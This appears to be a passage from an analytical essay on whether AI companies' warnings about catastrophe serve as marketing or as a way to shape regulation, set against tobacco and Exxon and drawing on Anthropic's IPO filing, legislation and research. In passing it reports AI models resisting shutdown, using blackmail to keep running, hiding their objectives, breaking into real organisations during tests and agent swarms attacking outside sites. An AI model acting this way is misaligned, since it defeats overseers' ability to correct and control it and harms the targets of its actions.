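In September, Semafor's business reporters wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers would handle such warnings in a formal share offering. They wrote a spoof filing with "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring about the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic's actual S-1, the registration statement that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public, appeared on 26 October 2026.

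Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risk factors, or 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which also has an AI business, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes warnings that models might "resist shutdown" and resort to "blackmail" to keep running. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the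 damage from an AI catastrophe.

A prospectus is weak evidence of advertising, even though all of this would fit the kind of sales pitch Serazio describes. Securities law requires companies to disclose their risks, and shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers have good reason to list too many. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. The 93 pages may reflect legal caution more than a wish to impress.

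The Associated Press, in an article carried by Boston 25 News, described enormous risk, together with enormous potential, as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. It was referring to the company's reputation for safety, which Anthropic uses to win business customers. That reputation is worth more when customers think AI is dangerous, just as a careful airline gains more from its safety record when people are afraid of flying.

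Mowshowitz read the filing almost the opposite way. He thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. In his view, the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) mostly as a routine difficulty.

The passages that reporters quoted partly support him. Anthropic was guarded about extinction, tying the risk to AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misused them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but none of the quoted passages contains such a figure. Many of the warnings also end in ordinary business language. For example, Anthropic warned that if models improve too fast for it to make them safe, this "could adversely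 affect our business". The State of AI, a small website, had predicted that the lawyers would present catastrophe as a matter of liability, regulation and damage to reputation, and they largely did.

But blackmail and hidden objectives are hard to call routine, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) refers to "repeated mention" of existential risks, whereas Mowshowitz found only a brief mention. He seems right about the tone on extinction but less convincing about the rest. To the extent that he is right, the filing counts against the view that the warnings are marketing, because a company that expected warnings of danger to raise its share price would hardly have toned them down in the one document written for people deciding whether to buy the shares.

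### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, then sold 980 million shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. According to WPXI, it was the largest public offering on record, and the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reported that the industry was waiting for a market signal on whether safety measures raise or lower a company's value, but the single price from this sale can't provide one. Investors bought the shares after reading about existential risk, so the warnings did not prevent the sale. To show that the warnings raised the price, we would need to know what the same investors would have paid if the company had never issued them, and that amount might have been $60 or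 $120.

The rise above the first price range also doesn't show how the warnings affected the price. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before any roadshow. Anthropic set the $70 to $78 range when its roadshow began, so the banks and their clients already had the warnings by then. The warnings were therefore not new information when the price rose to $83 and then to $97.17.

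There are plenty of other explanations for the demand. Cybernews' *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown by 47% in a single quarter. Anthropic was also the first frontier AI company to list its shares, and one analyst suggested that some buyers didn't want to miss a rare opportunity. Another firm estimated that funds which automatically follow a stock index, and so buy regardless of the risks a company discloses, would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Some investors may even have valued the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said before the listing that this might lower the price for some of them.

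At the opening bell, Amodei stressed the company's commitment to keeping humans in control of AI, talked about curing diseases, and said that he was "extremely optimistic". He chose to reassure people and said little about catastrophe, even though the impression that his company's AI was dangerously powerful might have been worth most to him that day.

### What the warnings have cost

In its S-1, Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the consequences the company thought possible, including investigations, selective use of the rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic said it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI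 policy, and expected to continue. The filing doesn't name President Trump, but Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios as saying "the subtext is clear".

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had just been the only large AI company to support a California law that requires AI developers to disclose more about safety. Whether companies use warnings to shape regulation in their favour is a question about politics more than sales, but the accusation itself hurt the company.

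In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

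The lost contracts were small relative to Anthropic's revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* reports that government agencies provided less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. More immediate damage came in June, when the Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warned investors that similar ones could be imposed again.

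Not all of this happened because Anthropic warned people about AI. The dispute with the Pentagon began when Anthropic refused to agree that the government could use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company could refuse those terms without ever mentioning extinction. The export restrictions are more plausibly connected to the warnings, because a company that describes its own models as dangerous gives the government an argument for restricting them. Anthropic's disclosure does not prove that officials reasoned this way.

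Much of the political pressure on AI companies has causes other than their warnings about AI. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* reports that candidates of both parties had spent more than $35 million by August on midterm advertisements against data centres. Voters complained about land, water, electricity prices and jobs. AI companies would have faced these complaints even if no executive had ever mentioned human extinction, so warnings account for only part of the rising chance of regulation.

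Amodei (2026) seems to think that careless warnings backfire. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complains that people making sensational claims with too little evidence had made a political backlash inevitable a few years earlier, and he argues for discussing risks soberly instead. That advice makes sense both for anyone who wants the public to take a danger seriously and for a company that wants to look powerful without provoking the government.

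### Two models that companies held back

A company makes a stronger statement by keeping a model off the market than by publishing an essay, because it gives up sales. AI companies have done this at least twice, and critics loudly accused them of marketing. Enough time has passed to compare the claims with what followed.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user typed. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one because, it said, people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt, and headlines about an AI too dangerous to release did make OpenAI better known. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages.

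By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported a survey in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version, which had been freely available since August. The general worry about misuse was reasonable, since machine-written spam did become a common nuisance some years later, but GPT-2 did not cause it.

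Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It let selected organisations use the model for defence through a programme named Glasswing. The blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Danger and usefulness are almost the same thing here, because the skill that makes the model a threat to a water company's computers is also why the company wants access.

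The later evidence supports Anthropic's claims better than it supported OpenAI's. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR adds that it can't measure reliably beyond that point with its current tasks. This supports the claim that the model was unusually capable, though not specifically that it was good at breaking into computers.

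In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including the later Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The account is Anthropic's own, but a company is unlikely to invent accidental break-ins by its own models.

Critics called both decisions marketing, but later evidence supported one warning much better than the other. The label was a guess about motive and did not show whether the danger was real. Even the lost sales are an uncertain sign of sincerity, because Anthropic told investors that computing power was scarce and expensive, and a company in that position may lose little by serving only a few customers.

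### How to measure the effect

Economists have a standard way to estimate what a piece of news does to a company's value, called an event study. They take the share's return on the day of the news and subtract the return that its usual relationship with the market would predict:

unexpected return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The numbers a and b come from the share's behaviour before the news. Anthropic had no public share price before 19 November 2026, so a study of earlier warnings would need a substitute, possibly prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Mowshowitz used them to judge that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue.

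The researchers would also need warnings that were isolated from other relevant news. In September 2026 Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, so a study of the whole month would mix the effects of these events. The number of warnings needed depends on the size of the gain. Suppose that a share typically moves by 4% in a day for no identifiable reason. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), one or two isolated warnings would be enough to detect the 10% gain in the worked example, but detecting a 1% gain would take about 125.

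Even a clear jump in price could mislead, because companies often publish a warning together with a new model or an impressive test result, and investors might be paying for the result and ignoring the danger. To separate the two effects, researchers could give corporate buyers or investors the same product description and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would read only the description, another would also read a warning, and the third would also read an equally impressive boast that mentioned no danger. Participants would then say how much they would pay, how capable they thought the product was, and how much regulation they expected. If the boast raised the price they would pay as much as the warning did, companies would have no commercial reason to prefer warnings to boasts.

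### The three tests

Anthropic advertises the danger of AI, and no cigarette company did anything comparable in the decades it spent fighting the evidence on cancer. Whether Anthropic makes money this way is much less certain. The mechanism is plausible and at least one analyst believes in it, but neither the interviews nor the listing can show that the warnings raised the company's value.

Tobacco companies mostly did not gain commercially from saying their products were dangerous. They did profit from fear when they sold filters and low-tar brands to worried smokers, but they were selling reassurance, and smokers didn't choose cigarettes for seeming more lethal. Pesticides are a closer match to AI. Farmers buy a herbicide because it kills, and manufacturers have always advertised that power. Yet the herbicide maker Syngenta is one of the cases in which Goldberg and Vandenberg found the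 tactics of manufactured doubt. The company could advertise that its product killed weeds while disputing that it harmed anything else.

The doubt strategy depends on a company having an interest in denying harm. The commercial gain from calling a product dangerous removes that interest only for dangers that suggest a useful skill, and only while the gain from looking powerful exceeds the expected cost of regulation. Harm to children doesn't suggest a useful skill, and parents don't want a chatbot more because it might harm their child. In its S-1, Anthropic wrote that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" were not yet fully understood. That may be a fair account of the research, and Anthropic did disclose the risk. But a company that wanted to delay rules on chatbots for children could use the same words without giving up any sales.

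## Can warnings of future catastrophe do the political work that doubt once did?

Warnings about AI might protect a company from regulation even if they never won it a customer. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that reports on automated decision-making. He begins with the cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel, who asked for more evidence about a harm already happening. AI executives, he says, talk about harms that haven't happened yet. In his view, both approaches lead legislators to leave present harms alone.

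Kayser-Bril's main example is the EU's AI Act. In early 2023 politicians were still negotiating it and were worried about discrimination, false information and deepfakes. That March, Elon Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them kept to it. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words in September, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He imagines a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, but his argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, because he thinks it more likely that executives saw how powerful the story was and carried on with it.

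Some of Kayser-Bril's evidence is weak. The broken moratorium counts against the people who called for it, but Amodei was not defending the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because people could learn little about safety from such weak models. Kayser-Bril also claims that Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a high-speed railway in California. But the hyperloop was a promise of a better train, so it doesn't help explain why a company would frighten people about its own product.

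In another of his examples, the industry used ordinary doubt. At a March 2026 trial over whether Meta's and YouTube's products were addictive, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies.

### Two claims in one argument

Kayser-Bril combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that talk of future catastrophe shifts attention away from present harms by making them look small. The second is that it leads to regulatory capture, because companies get rules that suit them by presenting themselves as the only people who can control such dangerous systems.

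If warnings of extinction shift attention away from present harms, people who hear them should worry less about biased hiring software, and legislators should spend less time on it. Rules on present harms should come later or be weaker. If the warnings lead to regulatory capture, governments should adopt rules that cost the largest companies little but burden their rivals, and the largest companies should support those rules. Evidence for one claim can count against the other. For example, a strict new law on frontier models is hard to describe as delay, regardless of who asked for it.

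*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim down further, into three questions about each supposed effect of talking about existential risk: whether the effect is real, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. For instance, some critics say the talk draws investment into AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

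It is at least plausible that AI companies would want to shift attention away from present harms. As a writer in Undark pointed out, warning of a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than dealing with the harm its products do now.

### Do warnings make the public forget present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives shift the public's attention. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

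Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

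The extinction headlines worked on their own subject. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction claim is about what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
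|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. It needs adjusting here because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck.

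Six of the seven effects are increases, though only one is significant. The exception is the rating of impact in Study 2, which fell by almost half a point, just short of significance. This is the only sign of distraction in these figures, and it didn't reappear in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi's title is a little stronger than their results, since not finding a consistent effect doesn't show that there is none. Still, if a few headlines about extinction made people stop caring about deepfakes, a study of this size should have found it.

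However, participants in the study could rate both dangers as highly as they liked without having to choose between them, whereas a parliamentary committee has to divide a limited number of hearing days. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, advisers and party leaders, whose priorities may differ from the public's. For much the same reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction only in individuals, and leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

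If a legislative committee has ten days for hearings on AI, warnings of catastrophe might take five of them away from present harms, or they might persuade the committee to hold thirty days of hearings, with more time for everything. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. A proper test of the effect on legislators would count hearings, amendments and regulators' staff before and after the warnings of 2023.

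### What happened to the AI Act

The legislative history supports Kayser-Bril only in part. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it classed uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring and policing as high-risk. Parliament and the member states agreed on the main points of the final law in December 2023, nine months after the call for a moratorium. They had kept the high-risk duties and added duties for general-purpose models and a ban on most software that reads people's emotions at work or in school. If the warnings had drawn attention away from present harms, the parts of the law that address those harms should have shrunk in 2023.

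The late fight that November was over general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties, because they feared the duties would hurt Europe's own developers. They were trying to weaken the part of the law most relevant to the extinction warnings.

Present harms did lose out later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. If this is the watering down Kayser-Bril has in mind, the Commission proposed it about two years after von der Leyen's speech, not a few months. The Commission defended it as a simplification that would help European companies compete, so concern about competitiveness explains the delay better than fear of extinction does. The law also addressed some present harms by adding bans on AI-generated intimate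 imagery and child sexual abuse material.

California's legislature dealt with both kinds of harm in the same session. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), the bills lawmakers sent to the governor that year included two on independent evaluators of AI, one on screening orders for synthetic genes, and one requiring child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

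### What companies asked lawmakers for

Capture is easier to check, because companies have had to take sides on particular bills. California's SB 1047 was an early test in 2024. According to The Nation (2024), it covered only models larger and more expensive than the most powerful ones at the time, and required their developers to take safety measures. Start-ups would have been largely unaffected. If the big companies were using warnings to get safety laws passed, they could have supported this bill.

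Most frontier AI companies fought SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Anthropic hesitated over an earlier version but supported the bill after legislators took its comments into account. A second article in The Nation (2024) described "an extraordinary lobbying effort" against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

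Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought this proved the capture theory "exactly wrong", but a company seeking capture would still reject an expensive bill. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* points out that SB 1047 relied on legal liability for disasters that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A licensing system might favour established companies, but no company wants to be easier to sue. A company's position on a bill therefore needs to be read alongside what the bill would cost it.

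| Bill | Main cost to the company | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Binding safety measures and liability for disasters | For, after changes | Against | Against | Against |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Disclosure | For | Did not back it | Did not back it | Did not back it |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from 2027) | Disclosure | For | Not established | Not established | Not established |
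| Illinois SB 315 (by June 2026) | Disclosure | For | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the last three as transparency bills that Anthropic backed. They mostly require companies to publish information about safety, which a large company can do cheaply. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta didn't support even SB 53. A wish to avoid regulation altogether explains their record better than capture does. Anthropic was keenest on the bills that were cheap to comply with, which is consistent with capture but also with a company that believes its own warnings and accepts whatever regulation it can get.

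Asking for rules is not in itself a sign of bad faith. The Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation* describes how American airline leaders asked for federal oversight in the 1920s, when fatal crashes were routine and the industry could not grow without it. Congress responded with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, and regulation benefited both the airlines and their passengers.

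### The calls for regulation in September 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the two leading companies were both asking for binding law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that AI developers must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and during a test in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

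Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which bank supervisors sometimes have too. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. The third step was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said that none of this meant halting training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him about pacing.

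On 9 September OpenAI went further than it had before, calling on Congress to pass mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. It also endorsed the four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The company attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities.

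OpenAI had other reasons to want better publicity that week. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story in the Business Times, mentions that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI was warning about AI in general while keeping quiet about a particular incident. Some of its support for legislation also committed it to little. According to Diario TI, SB 813, one of the four bills, creates a process for approving independent evaluators but doesn't itself require any developer to hire one.

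Critics called all this capture. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that costly rules would stifle new companies and that the evaluators might not be independent. It reported that Anthropic was paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the proposal came from the company winning the race.

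The point about evaluators is serious, given what the tobacco companies achieved with scientists they paid. The point about start-ups is weaker. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved. They must also have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These rules would not apply to a new company until it was already large. OpenAI likewise wanted national rules for only a handful of companies, and none that restricted open models, which anyone can download.

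A speed limit on AI development could protect the leading company only if it slowed everyone equally. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in November Amodei proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve the next one. A company whose models were well behind the frontier would presumably not have to wait, and could use the time to catch up. An agreement among rivals to slow down together is more worrying, because competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to limit supply.

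### Would the strategy defeat itself?

In October Alexander returned to the subject on Astral Codex Ten. He described three theories about the warnings: that they advertise the product, distract from present harms, or are meant to get smaller competitors banned. He called all three "clearly false". As evidence that the warnings are sincere, he noted that independent experts are worried too and that several executives were worried before they had companies. He also said that these plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb".

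A company that wants to avoid regulation has good reason not to tell legislators that its product might kill everyone, because a legislator who believes it may vote to shut the company down. In its June framework, Anthropic asked for mandatory outside testing and an agency with the power to block or withdraw models. Anthropic could lose an entire product if the agency used that power.

But a company can benefit from supporting light rules if they make heavy ones less likely. Let C be the cost of a strict law, c the cost of a light one, p the probability of the strict law if the company does nothing, and r the probability once the company has backed the light law. Backing it pays when:

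c < (p − r) × C

Suppose a strict law would cost the company 40% of its value and a light one 2%. If supporting the light law cuts the chance of the strict one from 30% to 10%, it saves an expected 8% of the company's value (20% × 40%) and costs 2%. If the strict law was never likely, and support cuts its chance only from 3% to 1%, the expected saving is 0.8% and the company would do better to oppose both.

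Alexander's argument is therefore stronger for the early warnings than for the recent calls for legislation. In 2015 or 2023 a company had little strict regulation to fear, and a frightening warning could only make it more likely. By September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, a strict law was a real possibility, and a company could sensibly try to get a milder one passed first. That motive still doesn't explain why anyone would spend years making the strict law more likely.

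Anthropic came close to this case in the autumn, when a draft federal bill it had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the draft in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, comparing it with the FRONTIER Act, introduced that summer. Anthropic's draft had stronger transparency rules but weaker enforcement, and it overrode more state law. The industry has long asked for this kind of override, known as pre-emption, as Leicht notes in *The Flood* about another federal draft. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than it feared a government unable to restrain anyone.

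Charlie Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gave Anthropic some credit for a "pretty reasonable" bill, though he too thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some important ways. He suggested a respectable reason for the weaker emergency powers: a hostile president might abuse stronger ones against a company he disliked. That fear was reasonable given how the Trump administration had already treated Anthropic, but weaker powers also served the company's interests.

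*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces the reply in which Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft. He said it didn't include everything the company wanted. It left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept state law on liability, he said, and the company would revise the pre-emption section to leave states more freedom. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing an AI law that didn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

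Amodei's next proposals were stricter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. Mynavi News reports that he wanted federal law to set a minimum in many areas, with states free to go further, and wanted companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they followed the rules. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had released two frontier models earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

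A company that had failed to get light rules might publish such principles to repair its reputation, and so might a company that had wanted strict rules all along. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should make a stronger bill easier to pass. Mowshowitz's suspicion will look less likely if Anthropic then lobbies for the November principles, but he will have been largely right if it goes back to something like the leaked draft.

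### Delay without doubt

Warnings can also bring companies help from governments. In August 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, published an open letter about AI-assisted cyberattacks. They warned of a "limited window" to prepare and asked governments to fund cyber defence and give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. JB Branch of the watchdog group Public Citizen accused the industry of fighting regulation "tooth and nail" and then crying for help with a danger it had helped to create (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*).

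The accusation of hypocrisy is fairer to some signatories than to others, since Anthropic had supported several of the bills that its rivals resisted. Hypocrisy also doesn't make the warning false, and a hospital needs protection whoever caused the threat. Branch argued more convincingly that a threat serious enough to justify public money also justifies binding rules. OpenAI asked for such rules within weeks, so at least its stated position met that standard.

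On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei welcomed it for recommending steps like his embedded evaluators.

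Tobacco companies promoted voluntary agreements that they privately knew were ineffective, because the agreements kept binding rules away. No internal document shows that the AI companies think the same of this accord, and two of the signatories were publicly asking for legislation that month. But the accord could still keep binding rules away even if every signatory means to honour it, because a senator who doesn't want to vote on AI can say that the companies should have time to show results.

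Rules can therefore be delayed even when no one disputes the evidence. The Digital Omnibus postponed rules in Europe for the sake of competitiveness, and a fight over pre-emption could hold up an American law for years even if everyone involved agrees that AI is dangerous. It is much less clear that warnings of catastrophe help cause the delay. In 2026 they coincided with new laws in California and demands for stricter ones in Washington, which a company using warnings as a substitute for doubt would not want. The warnings may be more useful to a company as cover, because an executive who has told a committee that AI could be catastrophic is hard to accuse of denial and can then ask the committee to wait for a federal standard or the results of a voluntary audit.

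## Does it matter that the worst harms are forecasts?

A company that asks a committee to wait may simply be unsure how dangerous its product is. In 1953 the cigarette companies disputed a harm that doctors could already count. Nobody can count the victims of an AI catastrophe, because there hasn't been one. Doubt about it may therefore be honest in a way that the cigarette companies' doubt was not. (This applies only to catastrophe. Parents who sue over what a chatbot did to their child are not relying on a forecast.)

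The oil industry is the obvious problem for this argument. When Exxon's scientists began warning their managers about global warming in 1977, most of the harm was decades away, but the company still went on to dispute it in public.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by scientists at Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil. Seven internal memos and five published papers, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 projections of future temperature. Twelve of the projections came from models that the company's scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic collaborators.

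The team compared each projection with the temperatures later recorded, up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the gap between the predicted and measured trends. Ten of the 16 passed. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast, and when the team counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed. They also ran a second version of the test, which allowed for a scientist having understood the climate correctly but guessed wrong about future emissions. On that version, 12 of the 16 passed, or 9 of the 12. The paper's headline range of 63% to 83% spans the lowest and highest of these results.

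On average, the company's scientists expected the world to warm by 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04. Eighteen models from universities and governments projected an average of 0.19°C.

A projection with wide error bars passes this kind of test more easily, so the team also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one less accurate than the no-warming forecast scores below zero. The company's projections averaged 67%, against 69% for the academic and government models. A 1982 graph that Exxon had marked as proprietary scored 82%, although it narrowly failed the test of accuracy. The earliest projection, from 1977, predicted far too much warming and scored below zero on the version of the score that allowed for emissions.

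In public the company described the science differently. A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, denied having "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because "the models simply are not that good". A 1982 Exxon graph had implied a difference of 1.3°C. In documents from 1979 to 1985, Exxon had also predicted that human-caused warming would be detectable by about 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that scientific uncertainty limited its ability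 to judge the human role.

The case against Exxon depends on what its scientists were telling its managers at the time, not on the later accuracy of their forecasts, impressive as it is. Nobody in 1982 could check a forecast for 2019, and a manager who distrusted the models then might have been sincere. According to Supran and colleagues, the scientists never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen, and they put the uncertainty in their projections at about 21%, not much more than the 16% that academics gave. A company that hears this in private and tells the public that nothing is known is manufacturing doubt, even if the forecast later proves wrong.

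Supran and two colleagues had funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund, and two of the three have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies. Critics can reasonably hold this against the study's interpretations, but it matters less for the projections, which anyone can compare with the temperature record.

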